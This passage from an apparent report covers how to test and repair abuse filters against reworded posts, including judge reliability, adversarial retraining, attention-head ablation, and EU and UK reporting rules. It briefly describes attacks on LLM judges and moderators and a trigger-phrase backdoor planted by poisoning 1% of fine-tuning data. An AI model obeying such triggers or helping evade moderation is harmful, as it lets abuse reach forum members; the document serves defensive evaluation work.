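Attacks can also make a judge less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four widely used judges did little better than chance on chatbot answers obtained through attacks. Its 6,642 human labels cover only answers that another automatic judge had labeled harmful, and by the paper's count people agreed with that judge in only 1,437 cases. Attacks that make thousands of attempts and keep the best one benefited especially from these mistakes. A program that rewrites a forum post until the filter passes it and a judge labels it abusive could benefit in the same way.

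Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 chatbot answers. All eight agreed that 918 answers were failures and ten were successes. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human reader had counted as successes, so the judges were least reliable on the answers that determined the result. One judge rated the first of two chatbots more vulnerable, another rated the second more vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference.

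The wording of the question affects human judges' answers too. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) advises against asking whether two texts are similar, because people may call two sentences similar even when a one-word difference reverses the meaning. For a toxicity filter, the most useful question is whether the new text breaks the forum's rules. Judges should see the text as members would, alone or with the post it answers.

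### What to report with the result

A tester should first state who labelled the seeds, under which rules, and how often the labellers agreed. Of the 76 papers on attacking language models that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Rewriting often makes abuse milder, so readers are more likely to disagree about it. In the dataset studied in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators disagreed about 67.9% of the offensive posts and 35.5% of the normal ones.

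The report should also state whether people or a model judged the rewrites, what question they answered, and how many texts people checked. If a model did the judging, the report should include its version and instructions. Jian and colleagues use this judgment in their published rate by excluding posts whose meaning did not survive.

The number of tries can matter more than the method of attack. Shen and colleagues got 96.6% of their texts past Perspective with TextFooler, using an average of 329 queries per text. They then trained a copy of Perspective on its answers to several thousand other texts and tuned the attacks on the copy. When they sent each result to the real service once, 47.1% got through. The second figure is more relevant to a forum that bans people after a few removals.

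Chouldechova and colleagues show that unequal numbers of tries can distort a comparison. One published study reported an 89% success rate for its method against 31% for a rival, but it had picked the best of 392 answers for its own method and used a single answer for the other. They also found that sending unchanged prompts to a chatbot 50 times each got a harmful answer for 83% of them, not far below the 88% that another study reported for the best of 17 elaborate methods. An LLM moderator that sometimes gives a different answer to the same post could likewise let an unaltered post through after enough tries, so the tester should resubmit the unaltered seeds as often as the program submits rewrites.

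A tester should report the filter's threshold and, if the judge gives a score, the judge's cutoff. Wan and colleagues found that, with one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Finally, an evaluation should report the results of attacks on harmless text. Asthana and colleagues left these out because they expected few attackers to want false alarms, although they mention that someone could trick another user into posting text that gets that user banned. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a chatbot's safeguards block legitimate requests, and calls for tests of false alarms. Even forums that never face such attacks need this test to catch filters that merely react to strange wording.

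The sample has to be large enough to show a difference. Three of the four filters that Zhu and colleagues tested flagged three or four of the 126 harmless texts made from tweets, too few to tell those filters apart. A forum would need about 1,100 harmless texts in each test to reliably detect a false-alarm rate doubling from 2% to 4%.

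## Repairing the filter and testing it again

Once human readers have confirmed that a set of attacks is still abusive, a forum can use them to repair its filter. It can retrain the model, switch off parts of it, clean up each post before scoring, or send doubtful posts to human reviewers. A forum that rents its filter can't change the model, but it can clean up posts and use human reviewers. Any of these repairs can cause new errors.

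### Retraining on the attacks

Adversarial training means adding attacks, with their correct labels, to the data a filter learns from. Zhu and colleagues tried it with TaeBench, their collection of altered comments that had passed a series of automatic checks. They trained two small filters, DistilBERT and Detoxify, on Jigsaw's ordinary comments, then retrained them with different sets of attacks added:

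| Filter and added training data | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, nothing added | 75.0% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Unchecked toxic attacks | 16.6% | 76.3% | 79.2% |
| Checked toxic attacks | 14.6% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| Checked attacks, few harmless texts | 12.7% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| Checked attacks, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% | 82.0% |
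| Detoxify, nothing added | 54.3% | 1.6% | 84.0% |
| Unchecked toxic attacks | 22.9% | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| Checked toxic attacks | 23.3% | 23.0% | 82.8% |
| Checked attacks, few harmless texts | 22.8% | 20.6% | 83.0% |
| Checked attacks, balanced | 22.9% | 4.0% | 82.4% |

Training on toxic attacks alone cut DistilBERT's misses by about 60 percentage points but raised its false alarms by almost 19. It had probably learned to treat odd wording as a sign of abuse. When the team added an equal number of altered harmless texts, false alarms fell to 53.0%, slightly below their original rate, and misses rose only to 16.3%. Detoxify followed the same pattern. Balanced training cut its misses from 54.3% to 22.9% and raised its false alarms from 1.6% to 4.0%.

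Detoxify's false-alarm rates are less precise than they look. According to the paper, they were measured on the 1,575 texts made from Wikipedia comments, but the percentages only correspond to whole numbers of errors if there were 126 texts, which is the number made from tweets. If the tweet texts were used, Detoxify made two errors before the repair, 29 after training on checked toxic attacks and five after balanced training. That would also explain why the same model flagged 81.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts in the team's comparison of four filters.

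The team had too few usable harmless texts to balance the training data well. The data had 197,734 altered toxic texts but only 1,510 altered harmless ones, so the team had to repeat the harmless ones, about 130 times each if the balance was exact. The ToxicTrap programs took about 72 hours to attack the toxic seeds and 743 hours for the harmless ones, and few of the resulting harmless texts passed the checks. A forum could probably get more variety by asking moderators or a language model to write harmless posts that sound rude.

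Automatically checking the attacks used for training made little difference to the results. DistilBERT missed 16.6% after training on unchecked attacks and 14.6% after training on checked ones, while Detoxify did slightly better with the unchecked ones. A forum with limited time should therefore spend it checking the texts it uses for testing.

Zhu and colleagues describe the repaired filters as more robust against unseen attacks, but the training and test attacks came from the same 25 programs. Those programs had targeted three small filters, two of which were DistilBERT models trained on Jigsaw's data. Nobody ran new attacks on the repaired filters, so the 14.6% is the share of old attacks that still worked. New attacks got 18.3% of messages past the filter that Dinan and colleagues had already repaired twice, and a program with dozens of tries would probably have done better.

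Training on ordinary labelled posts instead of attacks is unlikely to help much, since it barely improved the three small LLMs that Jian and colleagues tested.

A forum that trains its filter on examples submitted by members also has to check who supplied them. Kath and colleagues describe research in which changing 1% of the data used to fine-tune an LLM was enough to make it produce harmful text in response to a trigger phrase. A similar attack might teach a filter to pass any post containing a particular phrase.

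### Switching off parts of the network

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tried a repair that needs no retraining. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, small units that control how much the other words affect how the model processes one word. If an attack works mainly through one head, setting that head's output to zero might stop it.

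They trained both models on Jigsaw comments and, separately, on ToxiGen's machine-written statements, which gave them four filters. They then attacked each filter on 7,400 texts with a program that had full access to the model. The program calculates how to shift the numbers that represent each word to increase the filter's error, then picks real words whose numbers are close to the shifted ones. They took the successful attacks, switched off one head at a time and counted how many texts the filter now judged correctly.

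| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Points recovered, one head off | Points recovered, five heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 67.9% | 50.5 | 84.9 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 32.6% | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 69.1% | 23.6 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 60.8% | 23.5 | 38.9 |

When the researchers picked the head using half of the attacks and tested it on the other half, the results changed by less than a point, so the recovery does not depend on a lucky choice of examples.

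The paper's headline figures cover only the successful attacks. It reports that attacks reduce every filter to near-zero accuracy, with 0.21% for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, but a filter is wrong by definition when an attack succeeds. Only 32.6% of the attacks on RoBERTa on Jigsaw succeeded, so its accuracy under attack over all 7,400 texts was probably between 62% and 67%, depending on whether the successes include texts it had already misjudged. The 70.4-point recovery is about 23 points when measured over all the texts.

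According to the abstract, the repair also lowers accuracy on unaltered text by at most 0.6 points. A table in the same paper shows that switching off the RoBERTa head behind the 70.4-point recovery lowers accuracy by 11.6 points, from 79.9% to 68.3%. Toxic comments made up 7.9% of the test behind the 0.6-point figure and half of the other test. The head mostly helps the filter recognise toxic text, so switching it off makes the filter miss more toxic comments, which has little effect on overall accuracy when such comments are rare.

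Furniturewala and Zubiaga also switched off two heads and varied the toxic share of the test set from 10% to 90%. Their results make it possible to separate the effect on toxic text from the effect on harmless text. If *t* is the toxic share, *T* the change in accuracy on toxic texts and *H* the change on harmless ones, the overall change is

*tT* + (1 − *t*)*H*.

Solving this with the results at 10% and 90% gives these estimates for the RoBERTa filter trained on Jigsaw:

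| | Change on toxic texts | Change on harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −41 points | +3 points |
| Successfully attacked | about 0 | +97 points |

The estimates fit the rest of the data well. For a test set that is half toxic, they predict a loss of 19.3 points on unaltered text and a gain of 48.5 on attacked text, and the paper reports 19.5 and 48.6. The BERT filter trained on Jigsaw follows the same pattern, losing about 21 points on unaltered toxic text and gaining none on attacked toxic text.

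On Jigsaw comments, the repair makes the filter more lenient. It undoes false alarms but recovers almost no disguised abuse, and the filter misses far more plain abuse than before. The headline figure looks so good because of the mix of attacks. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, so at least 1,832 of the 2,415 successful attacks on RoBERTa were harmless comments that the program had altered until the filter flagged them. A forum that worries about missed abuse should not use this repair on filters like these.

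On ToxiGen, the same calculation gives real gains on attacked toxic text, about 14 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa. But adding attacks to the training data worked better, recovering 45.3% of the attacked texts for BERT and 58.9% for RoBERTa, compared with 29.1% and 29.8% when two heads were turned off. This retraining did not lower accuracy on ToxiGen's unaltered text, but on Jigsaw it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa.

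They also tried training on shifted word representations instead of rewritten texts. RoBERTa trained this way on Jigsaw scored 69.0% on attacked texts after one pass through the data and 12.4% after the second. The paper's comparison uses the best of ten passes, which a forum could identify only by testing after each one.

The researchers extended the method to Meta's Llama Guard 2. Their attacks succeeded on 80.5% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, and switching off one of the model's 1,024 attention heads recovered 37.3 points. They did not measure how much this reduced performance on unaltered text, so the abstract's claim that the loss is at most 0.6 points is unsupported for this model.

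Recovery also differed by the group mentioned in the text. With two heads turned off, the BERT filter on Jigsaw recovered 67.1 points overall, but only 49.7 on comments that mention Black people and 57.5 on those that mention White people. The figures for Hindus (90.0) and people with learning disabilities (100) are unreliable because each is based on fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, recovery ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for statements about Native Americans, with an average of about 50 attacked statements per group. A repair that works on average could easily benefit some forum members much less than others.

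### Restoring disguised spelling

A forum can also undo disguised spellings before scoring a post, without changing the model. A program replaces look-alike symbols with the letters they resemble, removes stray spaces and punctuation inside words, and changes unknown spellings to the dictionary word they sound most like. Le and colleagues' collection of real misspellings, which groups words by sound, is an example of how such a dictionary could work.

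Restoring disguised comments to their original wording can recover at most the recall lost to the disguise. On the respelled comments that Ye and colleagues collected, that loss was about 14 points for Perspective and about 36 or more for the RoBERTa filter. With perfect restoration, the RoBERTa filter would again be the better choice.

A real program for correcting altered spelling would improve the filter less, because it has to guess the intended words. It also wouldn't help the filter catch abuse that contains no abusive words. Such abuse caused far more misses than altered spelling in the commercial services that Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited. Altered spelling will cause a larger share of misses on a forum where people are trying to evade the filter.

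The program's wrong guesses cause false alarms. A surname or a word from another language may be one letter away from an insult, and the program will sometimes "correct" it. It will also restore the sensitive words that news outlets and support groups disguise for good reasons. If the forum scores both versions of each post and acts on the higher score, it will still catch every abusive post it caught before, but it will also keep every old false alarm and may add new ones.

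On the forum with a million posts a day, 2% of them abusive, members' rewording got 1,200 abusive posts past the filter. Suppose half of these used spelling tricks and restoring the spelling exposes 80% of them, which adds 480 catches. Suppose the program also alters 5% of the 970,200 harmless posts that had passed, and the filter wrongly flags 2% of the altered versions. That adds 970 false alarms, about two for every extra catch. The forum could reduce false alarms by restoring a word only if the result is on a list of abusive terms, or it could send the newly flagged posts to a reviewer instead of removing them.

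Retraining on disguised comments can do some of the same work inside the model, as it did for Jigsaw's byte-based model.

### Sending uncertain posts to people

Any filter that returns a score can have two thresholds, like the small model in a cascade, with a person judging the posts that score between them. Reviewers catch some of the abuse that has been altered to score just below the removal threshold, and they approve harmless posts that the filter would otherwise have removed.

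A wider band means more work for moderators. On a forum with a million posts a day, a band that holds 1% of them leaves 10,000 posts to review each day. If one moderator can read 1,000 posts a day, the forum needs ten moderators for this work alone.

The band also misses the most effective disguises, because some misspelled insults score far below any level a forum could realistically review. A forum can also send a post to a person if its score jumps after spelling repair, or if a small model and an LLM disagree about it. Checking for disagreement is especially useful when the LLM returns a decision but no score.

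The reviewers' decisions can improve the filter without retraining. Kath and colleagues describe LLMSentry, a system that compares chatbot prompts with stored examples of harmful and harmless ones. People add examples, so the system can quickly block newly discovered tricks. A forum could store disguised posts in the same way, along with harmless posts that resemble them.

Human moderators are more likely to accept an incorrect explanation from an LLM when it is fluently worded, according to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, which summarises the survey by Kath and colleagues. The explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Reviewers should therefore read the post and the rule, and decide, before they see the model's reasons. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*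 that misleading feedback from reviewers can also sway LLM moderators, and that defensive instructions reduced the problem but did not end it.

### Testing after release

The attacks that a forum used to repair its filter can show whether the repair took hold, but not what an attacker would try next. After each repair, the forum needs results on five kinds of text:

- the old attacks, to confirm that the repair worked
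- new attacks made against the repaired filter, with the same attacker, tries and settings as the previous round
- abusive posts that nobody has altered, because a repair can cost recall on plain abuse
- ordinary harmless posts
- harmless posts altered in the same ways as the abusive ones

The retest should break its results down by language, harm type and group wherever it has enough texts. It should also report misses and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure hid a drop of about 41 points in the RoBERTa filter's recall.

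At least one source of attacks should stay out of training. Zhu and colleagues could have tested unseen attacks more fairly by training on 20 of their programs and testing on the other five. A forum that relies on its moderators can likewise reserve the attacks of two or three people for testing.

Some rounds will bring no improvement, like the fourth that Vidgen and colleagues ran. When the error rate stops falling, another round of retraining will probably help less than adding reviewers or handling members' reports faster.

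The forum should rerun the whole test whenever it changes the model, the supplier, the threshold, the written policy or the program that restores spelling. A supplier can change the model without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, so the forum should also retest when the weekly scores of its fixed set of old posts change.

Even a good test covers only the attacks that testers thought of, so reviewers also have to read some of the posts that the filter let through. Reading a random sample is inefficient. On the forum with a million posts a day, about 972,200 pass the filter, and 2,000 of those are abusive before anyone rewords posts to evade it. A reviewer who reads 2,000 passed posts at random will find about four abusive ones, and the resulting estimate of daily misses will typically be wrong by about 1,000.

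A better plan is to sort the passed posts by score, divide them into groups and sample the highest-scoring group more heavily. If group *i* contains *Nᵢ* posts, and the reviewer reads *nᵢ* of them and finds *mᵢ* abusive, the estimated number of misses is the sum over all groups of

*Nᵢmᵢ* / *nᵢ*.

Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring posts. If the reviewer reads 500 posts from that group and 1,500 from the rest, the typical error falls from about 1,000 to about 740. Most of the remaining error comes from well-disguised posts with low scores, because each one the reviewer finds stands for about 635 posts. If the reviewer repeats this every week for three months, the error in the average falls to about 200, which is enough to notice a 50% rise in misses.

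### What to ask a platform for

Most published moderation figures are counts, such as the number of posts that software removed. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that such counts can't show how often the software is wrong, because somebody has to judge its decisions. A journalist, researcher or member who wants to know whether a platform's filter works should ask for:

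- recall, precision and the false-alarm rate for each filter and language, with the number of posts behind each figure
- how the platform chose those posts, and whether the sample included posts that the filter had passed
- who labelled them, under which rules, and how often the labellers agreed
- the version of the filter tested, the threshold, the test date and any changes since
- who attacked the filter, how many tries they had, and whether they attacked the current version
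- false alarms on harmless posts that quote, discuss or resemble abuse, and differences between groups
- the share of all views that went to posts breaking the rules
- how many decisions a person reviewed, and how many of those the person reversed

The question about passed posts is the most revealing. A platform that has never sampled them can't know its recall, whatever figure it publishes.

Platforms can keep the working attacks out of the published answers and give them to an auditor in confidence.

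### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act supports some of these requests. It requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year (Council of the European Union, 2022). Under Article 15, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large online platform (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Many forums therefore have no duty to publish an error rate.

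Under Article 42, very large platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by each official EU language in which they use automated tools.

The Digital Services Act does not define accuracy. In 2023, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* pointed out that the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when abuse is rare, and that the Act does not specify which posts to test on or whose labels to treat as correct.

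The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) fills part of this gap. It sets a standard form for the reports, with separate rows for each classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. Platforms must describe how they calculated the figures and, where possible, how errors vary between groups such as demographic categories. They must also give a measure of exposure to content that breaks the law or their rules, such as its share of all views. They may choose to add other measures, such as the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

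On the form, platforms report these figures for "automatically removed content". That works for precision, but recall also depends on the abusive posts that stayed up. A platform could fill in the recall row from a sample of all posts or from old labelled comments, and the two could give very different results. Readers will have to check the description of the method to see which was used.

The form applies to data from 1 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the first reports were due in the last week of February 2026. The first reports to cover a full calendar year, 2026, are due by the end of February 2027. Reports must stay public for at least five years, which will let outsiders compare a platform's figures before and after it changes its filter.

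Reports alone are hard to trust. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long regarded them as public relations. The Act requires independent audits of very large platforms, which Zornetta considers one of its most significant responses to unverifiable figures. The platforms must publish the audit reports within three months of receiving them, but may remove information that would create significant security weaknesses, as long as they give regulators the full version. Results of adversarial tests could fall under that exception. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, though a platform can ask for changes to the request on similar security grounds.

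The Act also affects repairs. Online platforms above the small-enterprise limit must have qualified staff supervise decisions on appeals, so software can't decide them alone. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific reason for removing or hiding their posts, and has no exemption for small firms. It doesn't apply to deceptive bulk advertising or to users whose contact details the service lacks. A forum in the EU therefore can't rely on hiding posts silently to keep evaders guessing. The attackers in EvoHarmBench received a reason for every decision, which is fairly close to the situation on a European forum.

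None of these provisions specifically requires platforms to report how their filters perform under attack. A platform can meet the reporting duty with a recall figure from ordinary posts, even if a user who tries ten spellings usually gets past the filter.

### What the UK requires

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) leaves the accuracy of automated detection mainly to the regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom writes codes of practice that describe how services can meet their duties on illegal content, children's safety and fraudulent advertising. Paragraph 13 of Schedule 4 requires Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias automated detection technology is before recommending it in a code. Ofcom may add principles or refer to technical standards, but the paragraph does not require a platform to publish an error rate.

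*Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) defines this technology broadly enough to include keyword lists and classifiers that scan posts for particular kinds of content, but excludes the same tools when a service uses them in response to a user's report. The rules can therefore cover a filter that scores every new post but not one that scores only reported posts.

Ofcom's current proposals mostly don't cover toxicity filters. *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, from SCL, a UK society for technology law, lists the harms that the proposed measures would cover: fraud and financial offences, child sexual abuse images and links to them, grooming, and encouraging suicide. Insults and general abuse are not on the list, so a UK forum that filters them would not have to meet the proposals' accuracy principles.
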